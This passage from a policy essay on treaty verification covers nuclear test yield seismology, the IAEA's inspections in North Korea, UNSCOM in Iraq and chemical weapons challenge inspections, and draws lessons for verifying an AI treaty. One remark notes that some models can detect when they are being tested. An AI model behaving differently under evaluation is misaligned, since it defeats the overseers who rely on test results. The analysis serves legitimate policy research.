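Under the treaty's protocol, each side would describe the geology of its test sites and report the yields of two explosions in each geologically distinct area. The other side could use these "calibration shots" to correct its measurements. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the US Senate withheld its consent partly because of doubts that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. Even if the exchange had taken place, the treaty would have given neither side a way to check the yields the other reported.

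### From seismic waves to kilotons

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how analysts estimated a yield from thousands of kilometres away. They first measured the explosion's P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth, and calculated a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + B

A is the size of the wave in nanometres, T is the duration of one cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave ten times as large adds one unit of magnitude. The analysts then converted magnitude to yield with a formula of the form

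m = a + b log Y + bias correction

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b come from explosions whose yields are already known. American analysts had these figures for their own tests and some French ones, but for only a few Soviet ones. The US government classified the constants it used, so outsiders could not fully check its calculations.

The bias correction was necessary because the two countries' test sites lie on different kinds of rock. The Nevada site lies above hot, possibly partly molten rock that absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly, so an explosion there looks larger on distant seismometers than the same explosion in Nevada.

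Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give formulas for both sites that researchers had worked out by the 1990s:

- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk should have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula by mistake would calculate log Y as (6.08 − 3.92)/0.81, or 2.67, which is a yield of about 470 kilotons. A test exactly at the limit would therefore appear to be about three times the limit. Slightly different formulas in the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) give about 420 kilotons.

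An error of e in the bias correction multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(e/b). If b is 0.75, an error of 0.35 multiplies the estimate by about 2.9, and even an error of 0.1 would make a 150-kiloton test look like one of 204 kilotons. Adding seismometers far from the test site would average out random errors but not this one, because the rock beneath the site affects every signal they receive.

### The accusations

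*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that scientists working for the US Defense Department had demonstrated the bias in the early 1970s. Evernden had done some of this work. The government accepted the principle in 1977 but chose a correction of only 0.2, although Evernden had presented evidence for at least 0.4.

The largest Soviet explosions at Semipalatinsk then grew from magnitude 5.8 to about 6.2. Without a correction, Evernden and Marsh's formula for Nevada converts 6.2 to about 630 kilotons. The government's correction of 0.2 reduces that to about 355 kilotons, and the 0.45 that Evernden and Marsh preferred reduces it to about 175. The choice of correction therefore largely determined whether the Soviet Union appeared to be cheating on a large scale.

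In January 1984, the Reagan administration reported that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit (Reagan Library, 1984). It repeated the accusation in March 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987).

The accusers argued mainly that some Soviet tests produced much stronger signals than American tests of 150 kilotons, and that the largest Soviet tests had become bigger about two years after the limit took effect, as if the Soviet Union had at first complied and then stopped. Some accusers also distrusted the bias correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid a confrontation, turning apparent violations of around 300 kilotons into permitted tests.

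### What the seismologists answered

The correction made Soviet tests look smaller, but the evidence for it required no assumption about Soviet honesty. Geophysicists had found signs of unusually hot rock under the western United States by measuring heat flow, electrical conductivity and the speed of seismic waves.

They could also estimate yields from surface waves, which travel along the Earth's crust and largely avoid the hot rock below. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that P waves, converted with the Nevada formula, gave yields three to four times as high as surface waves did. A correction of 0.35 to 0.45 brought the two methods into agreement.

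The increase in Soviet yields had innocent explanations too. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a similar increase had occurred at Semipalatinsk in the two years before the treaty. The Soviet Union might also have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site.

Random error explained most of the remaining apparent violations. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests. If a country tests exactly at a limit, about half its tests will appear to exceed it. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and colleagues calculated the yields of the six largest explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986. The average was 153 kilotons from P waves alone, and 150 when they added surface waves where possible.

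Some uncertainty remained. Evernden and Marsh, who used a larger correction than Sykes but a different formula for converting magnitude to yield, estimated the largest tests at about 175 kilotons. They suspected a small remaining error in the seismology, and argued that exceeding the 150-kiloton limit by that much would have given the Soviet Union no technical advantage. Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons and had little reason to excuse Soviet violations, also found no evidence of cheating.

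*Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, alleges that the accusations were known to be false from the start. The early research shows that the government had access to a better method, but not what the officials who made the accusations believed.

No court or joint panel ruled on the dispute. The US government made the accusation and also chose the correction, which it increased several times on the advice of its own scientific panels. The Soviet Union could deny the charge, but the missing yields would still be unknown. American scientists made much of the public case in the Soviet Union's defence.

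### Four ways to measure a yield

More accurate methods generally required more access. The table gives the Office of Technology Assessment's figures for explosions of about 150 kilotons. An uncertainty factor of 2 means the true yield has a 95% chance of being between half and twice the estimate.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | What the testing state must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Distant seismometers, not calibrated | 2 by the official estimate, 1.5 to 1.6 with newer methods | No foreign access |
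| Distant seismometers, calibrated | 1.3 | A few explosions of independently confirmed yield |
| CORRTEX, a cable beside the explosion | 1.3 | Foreign staff and equipment at every test |
| Chemical analysis of the radioactive debris | 1.1 | Access to the site and possibly information about the weapon's design |

The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX to measure the yield of every test above 50 kilotons. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the device and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and analysts calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens, which instruments record on the surface. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the device would change the result by about 50 kilotons, so foreign technicians would need to survey the hole precisely.

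Calibration offered the same accuracy with far fewer visits. Once American analysts had CORRTEX measurements of a few Soviet explosions, they could correct their seismic formula and go back to measuring yields from a distance.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Private scientists gained access first. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site. Americans and Soviets would run them together and publish the data.

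In late 1986, the New York Times reported that Reagan would ask the Senate to approve the treaty but would not let it take effect until the Soviet Union accepted new verification measures. In July 1987, Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure a Soviet test with both CORRTEX and seismometers, provided that Soviet scientists could do the same at an American test in Nevada. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories helped the diplomats in Geneva turn this proposal into a plan, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

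US and Soviet teams visited each other's test sites in January 1988. By August, Soviet technicians had been working with Americans in Nevada for four months. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* called the site one of the most sensitive US defence facilities. The first explosion, with a planned yield of 100 to 150 kilotons, took place in Nevada on 17 August, and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each side measured the yield on site at both explosions and shared the data from CORRTEX and distant seismometers.

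Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, very close to the on-site measurements. They used formulas derived before the experiment, so the result was a fair test of the seismologists' earlier work, although it covered only one explosion. It also supported their conclusion that past Soviet tests had complied, because a calibration applies to old recordings as well as new ones. The Office of Technology Assessment had already pointed out that a government hiding years of violations would have been unlikely to offer a calibration.

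The experiment did not settle which method to use. On the day of the second explosion, Reagan said that it had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept routine use of the method (Reagan Library, 1988). Seismologists could cite the same explosion as evidence that routine visits were unnecessary.

The verification protocol that followed allowed both methods. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) lists seismic monitoring of all tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, along with data exchanges, and credits the experiment with leading to ratification in December 1990. Politics also mattered, since Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and both governments wanted the problem solved. The Soviet Union's main test site closed in 1991, so the protocol was little used there. The case is therefore better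 evidence that rivals can resolve a dispute about measurement than that they will tolerate inspectors for decades.

### Capability has no kiloton

American and Soviet scientists argued about how to measure yield, but not about what it was. Both countries defined a kiloton as 10¹² calories of explosive energy. They may have differed slightly over which part of the energy to count, but an explosion still had one yield, and two working instruments would give similar readings.

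AI capability has no agreed unit, and a model's score depends on how the testers set up the test. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of a rule that would stop a training run once the model's hacking ability reached a set level on "some objective benchmark". The negotiators of 1974 could state their limit in kilotons, but states writing such a rule for AI would first have to agree on the benchmark.

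Unlike an explosion, some models can detect that they are being tested. The treaty's 150-kiloton limit also applied to the energy an explosion actually released, whereas a capability limit applies to the best performance a model could achieve.

### A joint calibration on a public model

Rival states could still calibrate their testers, most simply by using a model whose weights are public, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. American and Chinese testers could each download the weights, confirm that their files were identical and run the same tasks on their own computers. Neither side would have to hand over a model or admit anyone to a data centre.

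Suppose the Americans get 58% and the Chinese 46%. The teams then exchange their software and settings. If the Americans now get 46% and the Chinese 58%, the difference comes from the setup. If the scores don't change, the teams can grade each other's answers to see whether one side marks more strictly. Repeated runs would show how much of the gap was chance, and a review of the tasks might reveal errors in the answer key. The two governments could then write a single setup into a treaty, so that neither discovers during a crisis that the other used different rules.

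The 12-point difference might not be the same for another model. A model trained to use particular tools might show a gap of two points or thirty. Seismologists had a milder form of this problem. Evernden and Marsh found that a correction of 0.45 suited Semipalatinsk but 0.35 suited Novaya Zemlya, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that a calibration might be valid only for a limited area around the explosion. The 1974 protocol dealt with this by requiring two calibration shots for each distinct area. AI testers could similarly calibrate on several models from different developers, and repeat the calibration as models and tools changed.

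Even then, the calibration would be least reliable for a secret model more capable than any public one, which is the kind that inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence would most need to detect. Each side might also keep its best elicitation methods secret, because a technique that makes a model better at hacking has military value. Both teams could then report their results accurately and still agree on a score that was too low.

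A joint calibration could not show whether a state had declared all its models, or whether the model it submitted was the one it used. It also could not establish what score was dangerous, just as the 1988 experiment did not establish the 150-kiloton limit, which the treaty had already set.

States would give up little sovereignty in the exercise. They would reveal something about how they test models, but they could limit this by writing new tasks for the occasion and discarding them afterwards. Because the exercise would ask so little of states, it would also prove less than the exchange in 1988, when each government admitted its rival's scientists to a nuclear weapons site. Testing a public model would show that the testers could work together, but not that either state would open a secret laboratory.

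Daley recommends joint technical testing before governments commit to positions on a treaty. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles, and he suggests starting with unofficial exercises or parallel national ones.

Even with such testing, negotiators of an AI treaty would still have to make a political choice about how much doubt to accept, as negotiators did in 1963 when they argued over three inspections or seven. But the testing could prevent one mistake of the 1974 treaty, which postponed calibration until after ratification. Doubts about measurement then helped to delay ratification for years. Negotiators of an AI treaty could calibrate their tests before ratification, and before either side had accused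 the other of anything.

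## North Korea and Iraq: closed military sites and inspectors accused of spying

American analysts could estimate the size of a Soviet nuclear test without entering the Soviet Union, but inspectors who suspect that a state is hiding nuclear material usually have to search on site, and the state can refuse to let them in. North Korea refused in 1993, when the IAEA, the agency that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, had good evidence that the country's declaration was false. In Iraq the inspectors had much stronger legal powers, but American intelligence used their work as cover for spying.

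### Plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons. Its inspection agreement took effect in April 1992, nearly five years late. The agreement required North Korea to declare all its nuclear material, and it listed about 100 grams of separated plutonium, too little for a bomb. Officials said chemists had extracted the plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre.

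Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes how the IAEA tested this account. Inspectors wiped the insides of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle freshly purified plutonium, and laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the traces. One form of the metal, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium-241. Purification removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then reveals the date. If the chemists removed all of it, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 after t years is

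2^(t/14.3) − 1

because half of any quantity of plutonium-241 decays in about 14.3 years. Plutonium from 1990 should therefore have had a ratio of about 10% in 1992. Material from 1989 would have had about 16%, and material from 1991 about 5%. The IAEA's analyses suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in all three years.

The waste did not fit the declaration either. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. That share should be the same in plutonium and waste from the same rods, but it differed between the samples, so some of the waste must have come from other fuel. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and waste were like two gloves that don't match, and that there should be two more gloves somewhere (IAEA, 1993).

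North Korea answered that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for differences between fuel rods. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, according to Albright, but it did not explain the measurements from the glove boxes.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. It might be a few tens of grams if it came from an old research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the Yongbyon reactor. Albright gives an estimate of 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but warns that such figures may be too high because no analyst wanted to underestimate the danger.

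### Two sites under fresh earth

The IAEA needed to find the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Security Council that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, which needs special storage. Fischer (1997) recounts in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that the United States gave the agency satellite images of two likely waste stores at Yongbyon, both undeclared.

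One was a building 50 metres long, close to the plant where North Korea had separated its plutonium. IAEA officials visited it in September 1992, before they had the images, and saw a single storey with some military equipment inside. Older images showed two storeys, and trenches that might have held pipes from the plant. Workers had piled earth around the lower storey before the visit, and the officials had no equipment that could detect a hidden basement.

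The other site was outdoors and had the same pattern of round and square holes as waste stores beside Soviet-supplied research reactors. Workers later covered it with earth and planted trees on top.

### The refusal

North Korea had invited IAEA officials to visit any site they liked, but it withdrew the invitation when Blix asked to go back to the building and take samples from under the floor. On 9 February 1993 he formally requested a special inspection, which the agreement allows when a state's information and explanations are not adequate for the IAEA to do its job. The agency had never before requested one at an undeclared site.

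North Korea objected that both sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on intelligence from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that it had no interest in military matters unrelated to nuclear material, but that a state could not exempt a site by calling it military if inspectors had reason to think it relevant. Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided that his staff could still take samples. North Korea did not accept this offer of managed access.

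North Korea's government argued in March that accepting the inspection "would legitimize the espionage acts by the United States" and lead to demands for one military site after another. An honest government could have made the same argument, especially during a large American and South Korean military exercise, but the buried storey and the new trees make North Korea's version hard to believe.

The complaint about intelligence is harder to dismiss because the IAEA had no satellites of its own, so a hostile government could choose which images the agency saw. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts before it received any images. Baker notes that the IAEA still depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. An AI inspectorate would need similar tips, but its case for entering a military data centre would be stronger if it had first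 found a discrepancy itself.

### From the IAEA's Board to the Security Council

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 member states. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and the other members elect the rest. No member has a veto. In February 1993 the Board examined the satellite images in a closed session, declared access to the two sites "essential and urgent", and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice of withdrawal.

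On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was not complying with its inspection agreement, and that the IAEA could not verify that the country had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The Board could prove that North Korea had refused access, which was enough for a ruling without finding that it had built a bomb or even that it had a particular amount of plutonium.

The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it. On 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply, but it imposed no penalty. In June the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal the day before it was due to take effect. IAEA officials travelled to Pyongyang in September, where North Korean negotiators demanded an apology, the cancellation of the Board's resolutions and action against the staff responsible, according to the IAEA's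 *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

The inspectors also lost evidence because of the delay. In spring 1994 North Korea began to unload the Yongbyon reactor. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions, which would have helped show whether earlier fuel was missing. North Korea refused and emptied the reactor much faster than expected, using a machine that Western intelligence hadn't known about. By 2 June the inspectors could no longer tell where in the reactor the rods they wanted had been.

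The United States then sought sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and revived the negotiations. In October the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors worth about $4 billion. IAEA staff would monitor the freeze but would not enter the two suspect sites until much of the reactor project was complete. Fischer reports that this would take at least five to seven years.

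The inspectors never got into the closed military sites, and in 2002 the IAEA still could not verify North Korea's 1992 declaration. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and expelled the inspectors in 2009. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the agency now follows the programme through satellite images and public information.

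The finding helped bring about the talks that froze North Korea's plutonium production for several years. Fischer also credits the case with confirming the IAEA's right to request special inspections at undeclared sites and with setting a precedent for using national intelligence, but he calls the procedure very confrontational.

Iran's case had larger consequences. After an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there in 2002, the IAEA found violations and the Security Council eventually imposed sanctions. Wasil and colleagues describe how this led to the 2015 deal, under which Iran accepted extensive monitoring, and how the deal weakened after the United States withdrew in 2018. The Security Council can therefore penalize a state for violations that inspectors find, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoes the penalty. Two of them, the United States and China, could veto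 any penalty against themselves for breaking an AI treaty.

### Ten unexplained days of computing

An AI inspectorate could find a discrepancy much like North Korea's. The operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips might declare one training run of 10²⁴ operations and say that the chips were otherwise idle. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, that run should take a little over a day. If electricity records showed that the chips had worked at full load for twelve days, the operator would have left about nine-tenths of the computing undeclared.

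The inspectors would know that the declaration was false, but not whether the operator had trained a forbidden model, served ordinary customers or lent the chips to the army for permitted work. To find out, they would need the operator's logs or the models themselves, and the government could claim that these were military secrets. Better electricity meters would make the inspectors more certain of the discrepancy but would not give them access to the logs or models.

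Inspectors of AI models would also have less time than the IAEA had. Radioactive waste is bulky and lasts for centuries, whereas an operator can erase logs in seconds and send weights elsewhere in minutes. A treaty could require tamper-resistant meters and sealed copies of the logs from the start, so that the evidence would survive a dispute over access. It could also treat a refusal of access as a violation, as the IAEA's Board did, and penalize it without requiring proof of what was inside. Under MIRI's draft, the United States or China could veto even a finding that a state had violated the treaty.

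### The nuclear powers' voluntary inspections

North Korea accused the IAEA of a double standard. It wanted inspections of American bases in South Korea, where it said the United States still kept nuclear weapons. The IAEA had no authority to inspect American weapons there or anywhere else, because the NPT requires inspection only of states without nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. They accept inspection through voluntary offers, under which each government decides which of its facilities the IAEA may inspect.

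The United States offered to accept IAEA inspection in 1967, while diplomats were still negotiating the NPT. Countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that inspection would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while American companies escaped both. The resulting agreement, in force since 1980, covers American nuclear facilities except those "with direct national security significance". The US government decides which facilities are exempt and can remove a site from the list it gives the IAEA.

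A further agreement, in force since 2009, gives the IAEA access to more places and information but still lets the United States refuse access to any activity with direct national security significance, and to places and information connected with it. No outside body can overrule a refusal. North Korea was claiming a freedom to close military sites similar to the one the United States had by written agreement.

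The exclusion does little harm to the NPT's main purpose, because the treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons. Inspectors would gain little by proving that a nuclear-armed state had kept a particular batch of uranium out of its bombs. The IAEA also inspects very few of the sites that the United States offers for inspection.

A ban on superintelligence would have no such group of permitted owners. If an AI treaty copied the American exclusion, a government could withhold a model from inspection by declaring it important to national security. That claim would be easiest to make about the most capable models, so the states most able to break the ban would be the least open to inspection. A voluntary offer covering commercial models would give other countries' companies less reason to complain of unfair treatment, but it would leave out military models, as Trager and colleagues'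 certification scheme does.

### Iraq's presidential sites

Iraq could not limit inspection in this way. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Formally, the inspectors could go anywhere. The Council had good reason to insist on this access, since Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites.

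In 1997 Iraq announced that its presidential sites were off limits. UNSCOM suspected that the organisations protecting Saddam Hussein also ran the effort to hide weapons, so it wanted to inspect them. Coe and Vaynman note that protecting Saddam gave Iraq a reason to resist even if the sites held no weapons.

By February 1998 the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum in which Iraq again promised unrestricted access. The memorandum set special rules for eight presidential sites, which contained more than a thousand buildings. Senior diplomats would accompany the experts from UNSCOM and the IAEA there, and a commissioner appointed by Annan would lead the group. It also required the inspectors to respect Iraq's concerns about its security, sovereignty and dignity.

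The group visited all eight sites in March and April and found no banned weapons. The diplomats had helped to get the inspectors in, but the arrangement had caused delay. Iraq had had months to clear the buildings, so the inspectors learned little about what had once been in them.

Iraq stopped cooperating later that year. In December, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported the obstruction and withdrew his staff for their safety. The United States and Britain then began bombing, and Iraq did not let inspectors back in for almost four years.

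### Antennas in the camera network

Weeks after the bombing, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that American intelligence agencies had worked under UN cover to eavesdrop on the units that guarded Saddam Hussein and to track his movements. UNSCOM's leaders knew of an eavesdropping operation against these units, which were targeted because they were also hiding weapons from the inspectors. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), American officials called any other intelligence they received a byproduct of the weapons search and denied that they were trying to overthrow the Iraqi government.

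In March 1999, a more damaging report, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), described a separate operation that American officials had concealed from UNSCOM's chairmen. UNSCOM had installed cameras at more than 300 Iraqi factories and laboratories, and inspectors originally collected the tapes in person. In 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas inside that could intercept microwave communications between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which had little to do with banned weapons.

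The evidence is stronger for the eavesdropping operation that UNSCOM knew about, which the US government confirmed, than for the hidden antennas. Gellman's account of the antennas relies on documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman at the time, doubted the account because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything strange. But the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials.

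American officials told Gellman that they had weighed the risk of discrediting arms control and thought discovery unlikely. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed their purpose. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and in May 1997 asked the Americans for an explanation. Iraq had long said that the inspections were a cover for spying, and it was partly right, although it had also been hiding weapons programmes.

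Butler told associates that, if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers", and that such spying helped only those who reject serious arms control. A State Department spokesman argued that Iraq set no precedent, because other states accept inspection voluntarily. That should worry supporters of inspection more, since those states can also refuse to join a treaty. North Korea had little proof when it accused inspectors of spying, before the camera network existed, but any government that refuses inspectors today can point to Iraq.

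According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel recommended in 1999 that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. The commission that replaced UNSCOM adopted this rule. An AI inspectorate would find it harder to follow, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for American or Chinese companies and governments. Even if the UN hired them, it could not guarantee that they had stopped reporting to their former employers.

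Equipment is just as difficult, because an AI treaty might place sensors, network monitors or testing software inside a data centre, and any of these could have a hidden function, as the relay stations reportedly did. The inspected state would want to examine every device before installation. Ekeus thought Iraq's access to the stations made it almost impossible to hide antennas in them. But if Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians handled the equipment for months without finding them. A data centre's owner would have to search millions of lines of code as well as the hardware. A hidden program that copied the model's weights would do far more damage than an intercepted conversation.

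### What an empty search proved in 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a new Security Council resolution that ended the special treatment of presidential sites. Blix now led the UN commission, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA. Blix's teams visited about 400 sites in under four months. They found some banned missiles and empty chemical warheads, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

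Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that an Iraqi air force document suggested Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. He did not conclude that the agent still existed, and in March he asked for some more months of inspections. ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain replied that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed, and that the gaps in its declarations and its evasions showed it had not.

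Governments can draw very different conclusions from the same empty search. If p is a government's initial estimate of the chance that weapons exist, and d is the chance that inspectors would have found them, its estimate after a search that finds nothing should be

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If inspectors have a 60% chance of finding weapons that exist, and they find none, a government that began 90% sure that Iraq had weapons should still be 78% sure. One that began 20% sure should fall to 9%. Neither has made an error, and more inspections would bring their estimates together only slowly if they also disagreed about how good Iraq was at hiding weapons. A failure to find weapons cannot by itself be evidence that they exist, but obstruction can be, which is why the argument turned to Iraq's behaviour.

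The invasion began on 20 March 2003. An American-led team searched afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had done much of this secretly, without inspectors present or records that could later convince them, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone.

A state could end up in the same position by training a forbidden model and then secretly deleting it. Inspectors might find old test scores or a gap in the computing records, and the government would have no file to show them. Deleting a model leaves even less evidence than burning chemicals in the desert. A treaty that puts the burden of proof on the developer should therefore require states to keep their training records and to delete forbidden models in front of inspectors. The inspectors could not rule out a copy elsewhere, but they could confirm which file the state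 had deleted and when.

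## Chemical and biological weapons: surprise inspection accepted and refused

Iraq had to accept inspectors because it had lost a war. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, agreed in advance to let inspectors search any site on their territory at short notice, including military sites. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and an attempt to add them failed in 2001. Chemical plants and biology laboratories, like data centres, are used mostly for legitimate work, so the two treaties provide evidence about when states will open such places to foreign inspectors.

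### A challenge inspection from request to report

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects plants that its members have declared. A member that suspects another of a violation, at a declared plant or anywhere else, can request a challenge inspection. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, states should first try to resolve their doubts through talks, but they are not required to.

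A government that believes a neighbour is filling shells with nerve gas at an army depot can send an inspection request to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-state Executive Council. The request must identify the site, the rule the neighbour may have broken and the grounds for suspicion. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 states, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. MIRI's draft AI treaty adapts this procedure but requires every council member to agree before an inspection can begin.

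The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the deadlines for the remaining steps.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the team lands | The Director-General tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
| 12 hours after landing | The inspected state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours after landing | It accepts the accuser's perimeter or proposes another |
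| 36 hours after landing | It brings the team to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after landing | It lets the team inside |
| 84 hours after entry | The team finishes, unless the inspected state agrees to an extension |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The inspected state receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits the final report |

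The perimeter stage is a negotiation about where the inspectors may set up. The accuser draws a line at least ten metres outside any building. The inspected state can propose a wider line if it encloses the whole original area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the wider line prevails. The state must still give access to the area the accuser asked for, so the dispute can delay the inspectors but not exclude them.

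While they wait, the inspectors can film the exits and take samples of air and soil in a 50-metre band around the site. They can search departing lorries, but not people or their private cars. This is a reasonable compromise when the contraband is tonnes of nerve gas, but an employee could carry an AI model out of a data centre on a portable drive without being searched.

Nobody from the accusing or accused country may serve on the team, although the accuser can send an observer if the accused agrees. The final report covers what the inspectors found and how well the inspected state cooperated. The OPCW keeps the sensitive details in a confidential appendix. The Executive Council then votes on whether the state broke the treaty. A decision requires two-thirds of its members, or 28 votes, and no state has a veto.

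### Managed access

In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections that no state could refuse. By 1991 it had decided that this would expose too many of its own secrets, and the negotiators settled on managed access, which lets the inspected state hide sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. At the army depot, the officers in charge could:

- remove confidential papers and cover displays, stores and equipment
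- log off computers
- let the inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms at random, instead of opening all of them
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists, or what those chemicals break down into
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area.

The officers may use these measures only to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If they cover an object, they must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it has no connection to such weapons. They might lift a corner of the sheet, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

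Limiting sampling to listed chemicals stops inspectors from learning the recipe for a new explosive or rocket fuel, but it also stops them from detecting any poison that is missing from the lists. The lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. An AI inspectorate that could test only for listed abilities would miss unlisted ones in the same way, and new AI abilities appear much faster than new nerve agents.

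### The president's power to refuse

The Convention allows a state to protect its secrets during an inspection, but not to turn the inspectors away. Title 22 of the U.S. Code nevertheless allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. Congress passed this provision in 1998, the year after the United States joined the treaty.

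The same law requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner withholds consent. A judge would have to find probable cause, partly from evidence supplied by the accusing state. That state might then have to choose between revealing its intelligence sources to an American court and losing the inspection. The Senate also insisted that no sample collected in the United States go to a laboratory abroad.

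A refusal would break the treaty, and the Executive Council could find the United States in violation. But a president who feared what inspectors might see could prefer that to letting them in. No president has faced this choice in a challenge inspection, so in practice the law has so far only given other governments an example to copy. Negotiators of an AI treaty would need to deal with this problem before ratification, because a legislature could accept unrestricted inspection in principle and then take it back in the implementing law.

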